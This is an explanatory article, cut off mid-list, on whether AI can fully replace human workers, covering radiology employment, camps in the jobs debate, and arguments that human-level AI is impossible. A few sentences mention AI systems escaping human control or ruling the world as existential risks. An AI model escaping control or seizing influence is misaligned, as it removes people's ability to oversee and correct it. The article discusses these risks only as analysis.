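# Can AI fully replace human workers and decision-makers? The arguments that it cannot

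## What would it take for AI to replace human workers and decision-makers completely?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as recognising images, writing text and computer code, forecasting, and recommending a course of action. Most current systems learn these abilities from large collections of examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022, AI has spread through offices and hospitals, and economists, computer scientists and philosophers have argued over how much human work it will take over. Some technology executives expect it to displace a large share of office workers within a few years. Many researchers doubt that it will ever replace people in general, but their reasons have little in common, so a reply to one often doesn't answer the others.

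### From one task to all work

A task is one unit of work, such as reading a chest X-ray or drafting a contract clause. A job is a set of tasks that one person does. Full substitution means AI does all the tasks in a body of work, including checking and correction, so that the work needs no human. A general substitute would be an AI system, or set of systems, that could fully substitute for people in nearly all kinds of work and decisions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. AGI would not automatically be a general substitute, because it could be unable to do physical work, and a court could refuse to let it pass sentence.

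Automating most of a job's tasks does not automate the job, partly because the tasks are hard to separate. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives the example of a financial manager who builds financial models and makes investment decisions. The manager could hand the modelling to AI, but may still want to work through the model to understand its assumptions, or want an analyst who can explain the first draft and argue about it.

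Jobs can still disappear without full substitution. In another of Tawil's examples, a shop replaces four cashiers with four self-checkout kiosks and one employee who oversees them. Three people lose their jobs, even though the checkout still needs a human. Showing that AI cannot do all of a job therefore does not show that the people who do it will keep their jobs.

Automating all work is harder still than automating one job. Elevator operators and typists have largely disappeared, and people moved into other occupations. According to Tawil, 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. To replace human workers completely, AI would have to do the new jobs as well as the old ones. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), holds that AI cannot yet do any job from 2022 from end to end, not even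 translation or customer support. His claim is hard to test because firms usually reorganise the work around the software, so the 2022 job no longer exists in its old form.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

People who say that AI cannot replace human workers may mean that replacement is impossible in principle, because no machine of any design could do some part of what people do. The failures of existing machines cannot establish this claim, since it covers all possible machines. It needs an argument about computation, minds or the physical world. That argument would fail if one of its steps were faulty, and a single machine that did the disputed work would refute the claim.

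A more modest position is that known methods cannot fully replace people. Tawil attributes this view to the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who think human-level work will require fundamentally new ideas that may or may not come. The claim concerns only current methods, so systems built with roughly today's techniques would refute it by doing whole jobs reliably in ordinary workplaces. A high score on a benchmark, a standard test with known answers, would only weaken it, because tests leave out much of what makes a workplace difficult.

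Replacing workers might also be possible but unprofitable. An employer has to compare wages with the cost of buying and installing the software, checking its output and compensating people harmed by its mistakes. Demonstrations of AI's skill do not establish which costs less. If firms replaced their staff with AI and stayed profitable for several years, that would show that replacement was profitable in their industry, but only at current AI prices and wages, both of which change.

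The last claim is that replacement should not be allowed, even where it is possible and profitable. This is a judgement about what people ought to do, so measurements of accuracy cannot refute it by themselves, but evidence can bear on some of the reasons for it. If trials find that humans do not catch errors, that weakens the case for requiring a human signature as a check, but not the case for requiring one so that somebody is answerable for the decision. A legal ban is also different from a moral objection, because a legislature can repeal the ban without anyone having shown that it was wrong.

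### The radiologist

Radiologists interpret medical images, and some also treat patients with minimally invasive procedures. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most current AI), told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present, distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on many things outside a computer scientist's expertise. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he now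 expects radiologists to work alongside AI.

The ten years have passed, and AI is now common in radiology. Of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised, 1,041 are for radiology, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *This job has become the ultimate case study*. The radiologists she interviewed use AI to decide which scans need attention first, improve image quality and help summarise reports. Rad AI, founded by a former practising radiologist, sells software that writes the conclusions section of reports, which the company says saves close to an hour per shift.

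Employment of radiologists has not collapsed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* counts 28,700 radiologist jobs in the United States in 2025 and projects 29,600 for 2035, a rise of 3 percent, the same as for all occupations. An earlier survey by the bureau gave a higher estimate of 31,960, with a relative standard error of 5.2 percent, so the official counts don't reliably show a trend. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the number of active radiologists had grown by about 10 percent in ten years.

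Radiologists' pay is high on every measure, though the measures disagree. The Bureau's median for May 2025 is $420,860. The medical website Medscape found an average of $571,000, up about 9 percent in a year, but only about 177 radiologists took part, according to Stempniak's *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. A survey by the physicians' network Doximity put the 2025 increase at 6.6 percent, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*.

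Part of the explanation is that reading images is only one of a radiologist's tasks. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36 percent of their time reading images. They spent the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and reviewing orders for scans. Suppose software took over all the image reading and the other work grew in step with the number of scans. The same volume of scans would then need 64 percent of the staff, and volume would have to rise by about 56 percent to restore the old headcount. American imaging per insured patient grew by slightly more than that, 60 percent, between 2000 and 2008, while hospitals replaced film with digital systems and reports came back much faster. However, the growth required depends heavily on how much time radiologists spend reading images, and many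 now work remotely. For a radiologist who spent 80 percent of the day on images, volume would have to grow fivefold.

One cannot tell from the headcount which of the four obstacles keeps radiologists in work, though impossibility in principle seems to matter least. In eye care, a program named IDx-DR already screens photographs of the retina for diabetic disease with no physician reading the image, although only for adults without an earlier diagnosis and only when the pictures are sharp. Most of radiology does not require a body either. Dan Zeltzer of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues sorted about $45 billion of 2023 payments to doctors from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, by whether the service was physical. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*, non-physical services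 made up 96 percent of the payments in diagnostic radiology and 10 percent in orthopaedic surgery. The researchers did not test whether software could do the non-physical work safely.

The limits of known methods explain more. In September 2025, Mousa reported that most radiology models look for a single finding in one type of image, and that about 60 percent of them cover stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages. But these are commercial products, which lag behind research, partly because a developer who retrains an approved model must seek approval again. They are better evidence of what a hospital can buy than of what current methods can achieve. A system that could read any scan in an unfamiliar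 hospital, without anyone telling it what to look for, would remove this obstacle.

Even an accurate image-reading tool can add work and cost. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, since someone has to sort the true findings from the false. He also says in Smithsonian Magazine that software that is more reliable than a radiologist on average will still make some mistakes that a person would not, so the radiologist has to review many correct answers to find the rare wrong one. Many malpractice insurance contracts now cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has reviewed, because one faulty program could harm a great many patients. In Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026), however,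 the head of New York's public hospital system claims that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists", at a large saving, if regulation permitted. This is a forecast from someone with a budget to balance. To confirm it, a hospital would have to stop using radiologists to read images, pay its malpractice claims and still save money.

Regulation does stand in the way. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works alone than for software that assists a physician, and Medicare and Medicaid (the public programme for people on low incomes) pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. The payment rule also makes reading scans without a physician unprofitable, so what a hospital records as an economic obstacle may be a legal one. Repealing the rule would satisfy the New York executive, but it would not answer the moral argument against replacement. In an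 article described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis. But they argue that clinicians must stay accountable for treatment, because AI cannot accept risk on a patient's behalf or own the outcome.

Gans is more confident that AI will not displace people elsewhere because radiology, the job most obviously at risk, has survived. This inference is weaker than it looks, because licensing, insurance and payment rules protect radiologists in ways that most office workers cannot count on. Mousa herself points to content moderation, where machines make 94 percent of the decisions at Facebook and 98 percent at Instagram.

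### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the debate about AI and jobs into three loose camps. The alarmed expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, although Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that he has since said AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work. The patient expect displacement to take several decades or longer. They include the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology" like electricity and reject the idea that it will end human life. The excited think AI will create more opportunities for human labour than it destroys. Some trust markets to bring this about, while others, including the economist David Autor, think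 it depends on how employers and governments choose to use AI.

The camps disagree first about how soon AI will do a wide range of tasks reliably enough for employers to adopt it. The alarmed point to rapid gains in capability and strong incentives to cut costs, while the patient point to persistent errors, weak learning on the job and the time it takes to reorganise a company. The camps also disagree about how strongly and how quickly new work will appear. The excited expect cheaper services to raise demand and the tasks that AI cannot do to become more valuable. Some of those tasks may be what economists call weak links, which limit total output however well everything else is done. Weill Cornell Medicine's *How Will AI Impact the Future of the Clinical Workforce?* presents a similarly optimistic argument by the physician Dhruv Khullar that AI agents could leave the United States with more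 health professionals.

These camps do not correspond exactly to the four meanings of "cannot". The patient rely mostly on the limits of known methods and on cost, and many of them would agree that AI may eventually transform the economy. The alarmed make an argument that does not depend on AI replacing workers completely. In Tawil's account, they expect employers to keep teams of people to direct AI systems and verify the results, at least in the short term, and they think therapists, judges and construction workers will probably be safe for the immediate future. They fear that most of the office economy will come to resemble the kiosk with one attendant. Tawil adds that each camp could be right in turn, if adoption is slow for some years and a research breakthrough then removes the main obstacles.

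### Job loss and existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Mass unemployment, however severe, is not an existential risk if people survive it and can still recover.

Someone can therefore accept that AI will eliminate jobs without believing that it poses an existential risk. To eliminate a job, AI only has to do enough of its tasks cheaply enough. An existential catastrophe would require something more, such as AI systems escaping human control or an irreversible loss of human influence over the economy and the state. The alarmed camp's case rests on premises about what AI will be able to do, how quickly employers will adopt it and how few new jobs will follow, and a person can accept all of these and still think that people will remain in charge.

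## Is a machine with human-level intelligence impossible in principle?

If no machine could match human intelligence, better software and faster chips would never produce a general substitute for human workers. Few researchers who doubt AI claim that such a machine is impossible in principle. The fullest recent case for this claim is *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022), a book by Jobst Landgrebe, founder of the German AI company Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. In a review, Saba (2022) called it perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. Landgrebe and Smith restated their case and answered objections in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Other writers have reached similar conclusions from the theory of computation and from mathematical logic.

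### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith also count as AGI a machine that handles the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They think the only way to build AGI is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. This system is roughly the brain and nervous system insofar as they produce thought and behaviour. Computers only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so engineers would need a model accurate enough to predict what the human system does. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the human system is complex and that nobody can build such a model of a complex system. They conclude that nobody can emulate it and that AGI is therefore impossible.

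They use "impossible" to mean that mathematics rules out such a machine, not just that the technology is missing, as it is for a fusion power plant. One of their examples of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of working out whether any given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. In their view, no machine will ever have the general cognitive performance of even a crow.

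Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who believe that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that nothing non-physical happens in it, so a critic cannot answer them just by pointing out that the brain is a physical object. Their claim is about what mathematicians can write down. They use the term "logic system" for something like a clock, whose behaviour equations can capture and which an engineer can study apart from its surroundings. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the seven features that they use to distinguish a complex system from a logic system. A complex system's parts and boundaries change over time. The parts are of many kinds, affect one another in different ways and may take on new functions. All four basic forces of physics typically act in it at once. A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium, and its interface with its environment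 keeps shifting. It is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones, and it is non-ergodic. The weather, the stock market and every living organism are complex systems in this sense.

A process is ergodic when its average over a long time, along a single path, equals its average over all the paths it could have taken. Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how the two averages can differ. In each round a player flips a fair coin, and the player's wealth grows by 50 percent on heads or shrinks by 40 percent on tails. The average over all possible players rises by 5 percent a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But over many rounds a single player wins and loses about equally often, and each win and loss together multiply the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the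 average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player has about 50 cents, so the average is a poor prediction for almost every player.

Landgrebe and Smith see the same difficulty in machine learning. Training adjusts a model f to minimise its average error on n examples, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. This average is a good guide to later performance only if the later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. People and their surroundings keep producing new kinds of situations, so they conclude that no sample of past behaviour is adequate and that a low training error does not guarantee good performance on later cases.

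This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model without a guarantee may still work well, and people face new situations without a guarantee too. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet both averages take only two lines to calculate, so non-ergodicity alone does not make a process impossible to model mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that such a simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, and their case also depends on the other features of those systems.

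### Impossible, or beyond present mathematics?

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, grants that the brain is a complex system but objects to the claim that nobody can model one. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert an impossibility in principle but support only the weaker claim that no known method works. To prove that the halting problem has no solution, one supposes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind. They explain why each existing type of mathematical model fails, and add that the missing mathematics would have to be a more far-reaching advance than calculus and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come.

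Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority, and notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. He also points out that Landgrebe and Smith rely on a textbook on complex systems by Stefan Thurner and his co-authors, who reject the idea that such systems are incomprehensible and describe them as "algorithmic".

Rapaport is right that the proof is missing, but a long record of failure is still evidence that the problem is very hard. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that they still could not model its behaviour. This is discouraging for anyone who hoped to reach AGI by copying a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons.

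The same reviewer cites a principle from physics that seems to favour the other side. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computer, in his version a quantum computer, could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this is a conjecture. They add that running the simulation would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, the equation that governs them, and everything the brain exchanges with its environment, which is more than anyone could measure.

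Their reply works against plans to scan a brain into a computer particle by particle. But they say they are not claiming that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known. The remaining obstacle is getting the information, which is a practical problem, however large. They also argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. This seems irrelevant, because a human accountant also lives through only one course of events, and an exact simulation of her would presumably do the accounts as well as she does.

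### Copying the brain or matching what it does

The premise that matters most for work is that engineers can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human system. In Rapaport's terms, one program simulates another if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. Two programs that sort the same list of names by different methods simulate each other but don't emulate each other. He thinks AGI needs only simulation, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." In his view, the machine wouldn't even have to simulate a particular person, because human abilities vary and it would only have to perform somewhere within the human range.

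Simon makes a related distinction using hurricanes. Forecasters may never be able to predict, to the minute and the square mile, where a hurricane now at sea will come ashore, but they can build a model that produces storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, if human brains are too complex to model exactly, it may be impossible to make a digital copy of a particular person, but a new system with human-level intelligence could still be possible. He also doubts that complexity separates brains from software, because neural networks change their own parameters during training, can behave chaotically and settle into different states depending on where they start. He adds that it is unclear how much chaos a healthy brain contains.

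Landgrebe and Smith answer that the world outside the brain is complex too. Rapaport quotes them as saying that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for an AGI meant to substitute for people in complex tasks. This version of their argument bears most directly on labour, but the critics' reply is convincing. Simon asks whether people really cope with hurricanes and stock market crashes. If they do, they use rough approximations, often from computer models, so approximations are good enough. If they don't, a machine that also fails is no worse than a person. Rapaport applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars, for which Landgrebe and Smith want the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have never offered that, and he thinks we should compare the total number of serious accidents.

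Landgrebe and Smith (2026) write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. But they also regard the brain as a physical system, so at least one physical system has the ability. Nobody has a mathematical model of that system, and evolution produced it without one. Landgrebe and Smith reject proposals to repeat evolution in a computer, and they classify large neural networks as implicit models with the usual weaknesses. Researchers can measure how badly those weaknesses affect a network in unfamiliar situations, and the results may differ from one generation of systems to the next. The dispute is then about the limits of known methods rather than what any machine could do.

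### What Landgrebe and Smith said about conversation

The claims about language are the easiest to check. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI requires dialogue and that machine learning, though successful in translation, "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" outside very restricted settings. In the book they called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI and titled one section "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". The philosopher Ernie Lepore wrote in an endorsement at the front of the book that "AI must fail". Landgrebe and Smith's reason, which Rapaport quotes, was that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" the data needed to train a network whose responses would suit any given conversation as a whole. They expected conversation machines to miss puns and to answer an urgent cry for help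 with a routine question.

ChatGPT appeared a few months after the book. By 2023 the Astral Codex Ten reviewer thought that language models had mastered syntax and were making progress on meaning, but that their grasp of how context shapes meaning remained uncertain. Rapaport wrote in 2024 that ChatGPT arguably generates appropriate responses to whole conversations, although he denies that it understands them. In 2026 commercial chatbots hold long conversations on subjects not chosen in advance. They make mistakes, some serious, but developers evidently could collect enough text to train a network for ordinary conversation. Landgrebe and Smith could point to the failures and insist that a machine must handle "any given conversation", but by that standard people haven't mastered conversation either, since they also misread emergencies and miss puns, as Rapaport notes.

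This also weakens the link between language and general intelligence. If mastery of language were sufficient for AGI, a chatbot that converses well would either be an AGI or not have mastered language. Landgrebe and Smith have to say that it has not mastered language. A simpler explanation is that fluent conversation does not require general intelligence, which would make it a poor test for AGI.

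Landgrebe and Smith (2023) hold in *Why machines do not understand* that machines will never have consciousness or a will, and that software can only partly emulate a mind, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. A machine's ability to converse well cannot refute this, because they do not think that good performance proves understanding.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that test scores exaggerate what the newer systems can do. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. When a successor test, SWE-bench Pro, came out in 2025, leading models solved about 23 percent of its problems drawn from private code,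 while similar models solved over 70 percent of the problems on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, and that flawed tests are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

They nevertheless predict that tests made only of new material will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of text absent from their training. The figures they report do not fit this prediction well. A system that could only repeat what it had seen should solve almost none of the problems in private code, but the models solved nearly a quarter of them. The result suggests the much more modest conclusion that unfamiliar work is harder for AI.

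*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) recalls that computer scientists once wrongly announced that no machine would invent logical proofs or beat a top professional at Go. Landgrebe and Smith say that even friendly audiences usually expect their own prediction to be proved wrong too. Those mistakes justify some suspicion of this argument, but they don't identify an error in it.

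### Can a machine learn human behaviour from examples?

Another argument concerns the time that learning would take. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) treats the idea that human cognition is a form of computation as a useful tool. But it claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable. The proof concerns learning from data about human behaviour.

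Roughly, a problem is intractable if every method for solving it takes time that, in the hardest cases, grows faster than any fixed power of the input's size. For an input of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, summarised a talk in which van Rooij presented the result as NP-hardness. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

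*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) describes the learning problem, called AI-by-Learning, before criticising the proof. An idealised engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw examples from a distribution D, each a pair (s, b) of a situation and what a person did in it. Dr. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than a limit K, that behaves in a human-like way in situations from the same distribution.

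The standard is very low. Let B be the set of possible behaviours and B_s the behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Someone choosing at random would succeed with probability |B_s|/|B|, and the program only has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here n is the size of the input. The margin ε(n) may be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. The search for the program may also fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition. If even this task is intractable, building something that closely resembles a person must be harder still.

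The proof connects AI-by-Learning to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. In this problem, someone receives random strings of zeros and ones, each labelled zero or one, and is promised that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. The method would have a fair chance of finding a program that did noticeably better than a coin toss if a perfect program existed, and no chance if no good program existed. Repeating this enough times would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since nobody can do that, the fast method cannot exist.

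Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in their formal proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof depends on this broader definition because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance need not resemble anything a person does. It therefore shows that no method learns quickly from every distribution, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s, but not that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

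He replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to label those photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

This objection defeats the published proof. Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers seldom produce random strings of words. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure may succeed where a blind search would fail. Convolutional networks, for example, learn easily from photographs because their design matches how natural images are organised. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains something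 unlearnable.

Cryptography is a doubtful example. A person with pen and paper can scramble a message in a way that no observer could learn to predict, but a machine might learn to predict it if the training data included the person's working or the code for the procedure. Guerzhoy suggests that hiding both would leave a problem that is hard but no longer natural or interesting. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

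### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments uses a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that never yields a contradiction) that is strong enough for simple arithmetic has a statement, its Gödel sentence, that is true but that the system cannot prove. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that this statement is true, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of it: suppose I am the system F; I can see that F's Gödel sentence is true, and F cannot prove it; so I am not F. The standard reply is that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* F is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and a machine can prove this as well as a person can. To assert the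 sentence outright, the person would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system complicated enough to reproduce all human reasoning, which may well contain contradictions. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* stresses that no machine can compute what Turing showed to be uncomputable, but neither Lucas nor Penrose has shown that people can compute it.

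### What would follow for workers

Employers pay for results and seldom care how a worker or machine produces them. Payroll software, for example, calculates wages without emulating a clerk. If Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that nobody can copy the human brain in software, their result would have almost no implications for employment.

Landgrebe and Smith's claim about coping with an open-ended world would matter much more. If no combination of machines could handle new kinds of situations as well as people do, machines could not be a general substitute for human workers, because someone would have to take over whenever conditions changed unexpectedly. Many jobs would still be at risk, because a lot of work takes place in settings that change slowly, and developers can retrain a system when they do change. For example, radiology software loses accuracy on scans from unfamiliar hospitals,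 a small example of the shift that Landgrebe and Smith describe, but its makers can collect scans from those hospitals to retrain it.

Landgrebe and Smith do not expect their argument to protect jobs. They are enthusiastic about AI for specific purposes, and in 2026 they call language models "very effective and efficient" in software engineering, provided somebody reviews the output carefully. A firm could meet that condition with a few reviewers and far fewer programmers. In the book, as Rapaport quotes it, they write that the great challenge is "finding new occupations for those whose labour will be mechanised", and they expect society to meet it. They also firmly deny that machines will ever take control. They argue that a machine would need general intelligence to persuade people to help it build something smarter than itself. Rapaport is less reassured, and remarks that an AI might rule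 the world even if it could not understand a pun.

Even if the intractability proof were repaired, most work would still be exposed to automation. Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems of the near future "at best decoys", which seem to capture human thinking but do not. This is a serious objection for a scientist who wants to understand the mind. An insurance company, however, needs a system that settles claims correctly, and it would benefit if the system avoided mistakes a human clerk would make. The theorem would matter in jobs where success depends on responding as a person would, possibly including some kinds of care and negotiation.

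If Lucas and Penrose were right, people could recognise some mathematical truths that no machine could prove. Very few jobs depend on recognising such truths. Even research mathematicians spend most of their time deriving theorems from axioms that their colleagues accept, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a machine from doing that.

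## Can machines acquire the know-how that people cannot put into words?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when researchers were trying to give computers facts and rules for using them. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that skilled people don't work from rules, even if they once learned from them. He and his brother Stuart later illustrated this with driving. A learner changes gear at whatever speed the instructor names. After some practice, the driver also listens to the engine. An expert changes gear without thinking about speed or sound.

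Dreyfus also asked how anyone knows which rule applies. The safe distance from the car in front, for example, is different on ice than in a traffic jam. A programmer can add rules for both, but these will have exceptions too, and it isn't clear where the list would end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they have bodies and needs and are always in a particular situation, so what matters in it stands out to them. A computer that only stores facts would first have to work out which of them were relevant.

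Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, expressed a similar thought in 1966, when he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a friend's face, for example, without being able to say how. Know-how of this kind is tacit knowledge. Another of Polanyi's examples is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who begins to fall to one side steers into a curve, and to stay up the curve's radius r must satisfy

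1/r = g tan θ / v²,

where θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Hardly any cyclist knows this formula, and learning it would not enable anyone to ride. Yet it describes what cyclists do. If most skills are like this, they follow rules that nobody has stated, and a machine might find those rules. Dreyfus's claim is stronger, because he doubted that everyday skill rests on rules at all.

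### Work that nobody can program

In 2014 the economist David Autor turned Polanyi's remark into a claim about jobs, which he called Polanyi's paradox. A conventional program follows steps that a programmer wrote down, so employers can't use one to automate a task that workers can do but can't explain. Autor's examples ranged from breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl to writing a persuasive paragraph. He used the idea to help explain why computers had replaced so many clerks, who follow written procedures, while employment grew in the professions and in low-paid work such as cleaning.

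Driving was an early test of this kind of argument. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane suggested that a left turn across oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to reduce to rules. Google began developing driverless cars five years later. In 2020 Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a taxi service to the public in Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Autor had pointed out before then that Google's cars depended on detailed maps that people had prepared, so the engineers had partly simplified the problem instead of solving it.

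He also recognised that machine learning might get around the paradox, because nobody has to state the rule. Training needs examples and a way of measuring error. The people who supply the examples only have to do the task, or recognise when someone else has done it well. Phones now recognise their owners' faces, and chatbots write persuasive paragraphs. Programmers still can't write down what nobody can state, but this matters much less if they can collect enough suitable examples.

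In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus accepted that neural networks could learn without rules but asked how they would generalise. Many patterns fit any set of examples, and he thought only a network with something like human needs and a human body would settle on the patterns people see. The radiology model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages makes the kind of mistake he had in mind. However, chatbots have no bodies and still generalise well enough to discuss subjects that nobody chose in advance, so a body can't be necessary for all human-like generalisation.

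### Where the examples run out

Polanyi's paradox still holds for skills that have left few records. A machine operator who adjusts equipment by feel and sound produces no text or video that a model could learn from. A factory could fit sensors to the machine and record the operator for a year, so the obstacle is mostly cost. The recording would be worth the expense if thousands of factories used the same machine, but probably not if only one did.

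Other knowledge is specific to a single workplace. An experienced purchasing clerk may know that one supplier takes four weeks when it promises two, or that a certain customer will accept a late delivery but not an incomplete one. Training a model on more public data would not help, because this information was never public. A firm can give the model its emails and manuals, but new employees also learn by asking, watching and making mistakes, and a machine would have to learn in a similar way.

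The remaining difficulty is with skills that depend on touch. A video of someone threading a needle records where the fingers went, but not how hard they pressed or what they felt.

### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that natural selection has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so they work extremely well and feel effortless. Abstract reasoning is much more recent and people are not very good at it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them. If so, how easy a task is for people depends on how well evolution has equipped them for it, not on how simple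 the task is.

*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses this explanation to estimate which American jobs AI could eventually automate. It draws on an essay by the researcher Ege Erdil, who reasoned that if evolution has perfected a skill, people should differ little in how well they perform it. Tasks in which performance varies widely, such as mathematics, should therefore be easier to automate.

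Schaal had three AI models read more than 19,000 descriptions of tasks from a US government database that covers over 900 occupations. The models gave each task 0, 1 or 2 points on four factors, with 2 meaning the easiest to automate:

- **Performance variance (PV):** 2 if trained professionals differ greatly in how well they do the task.
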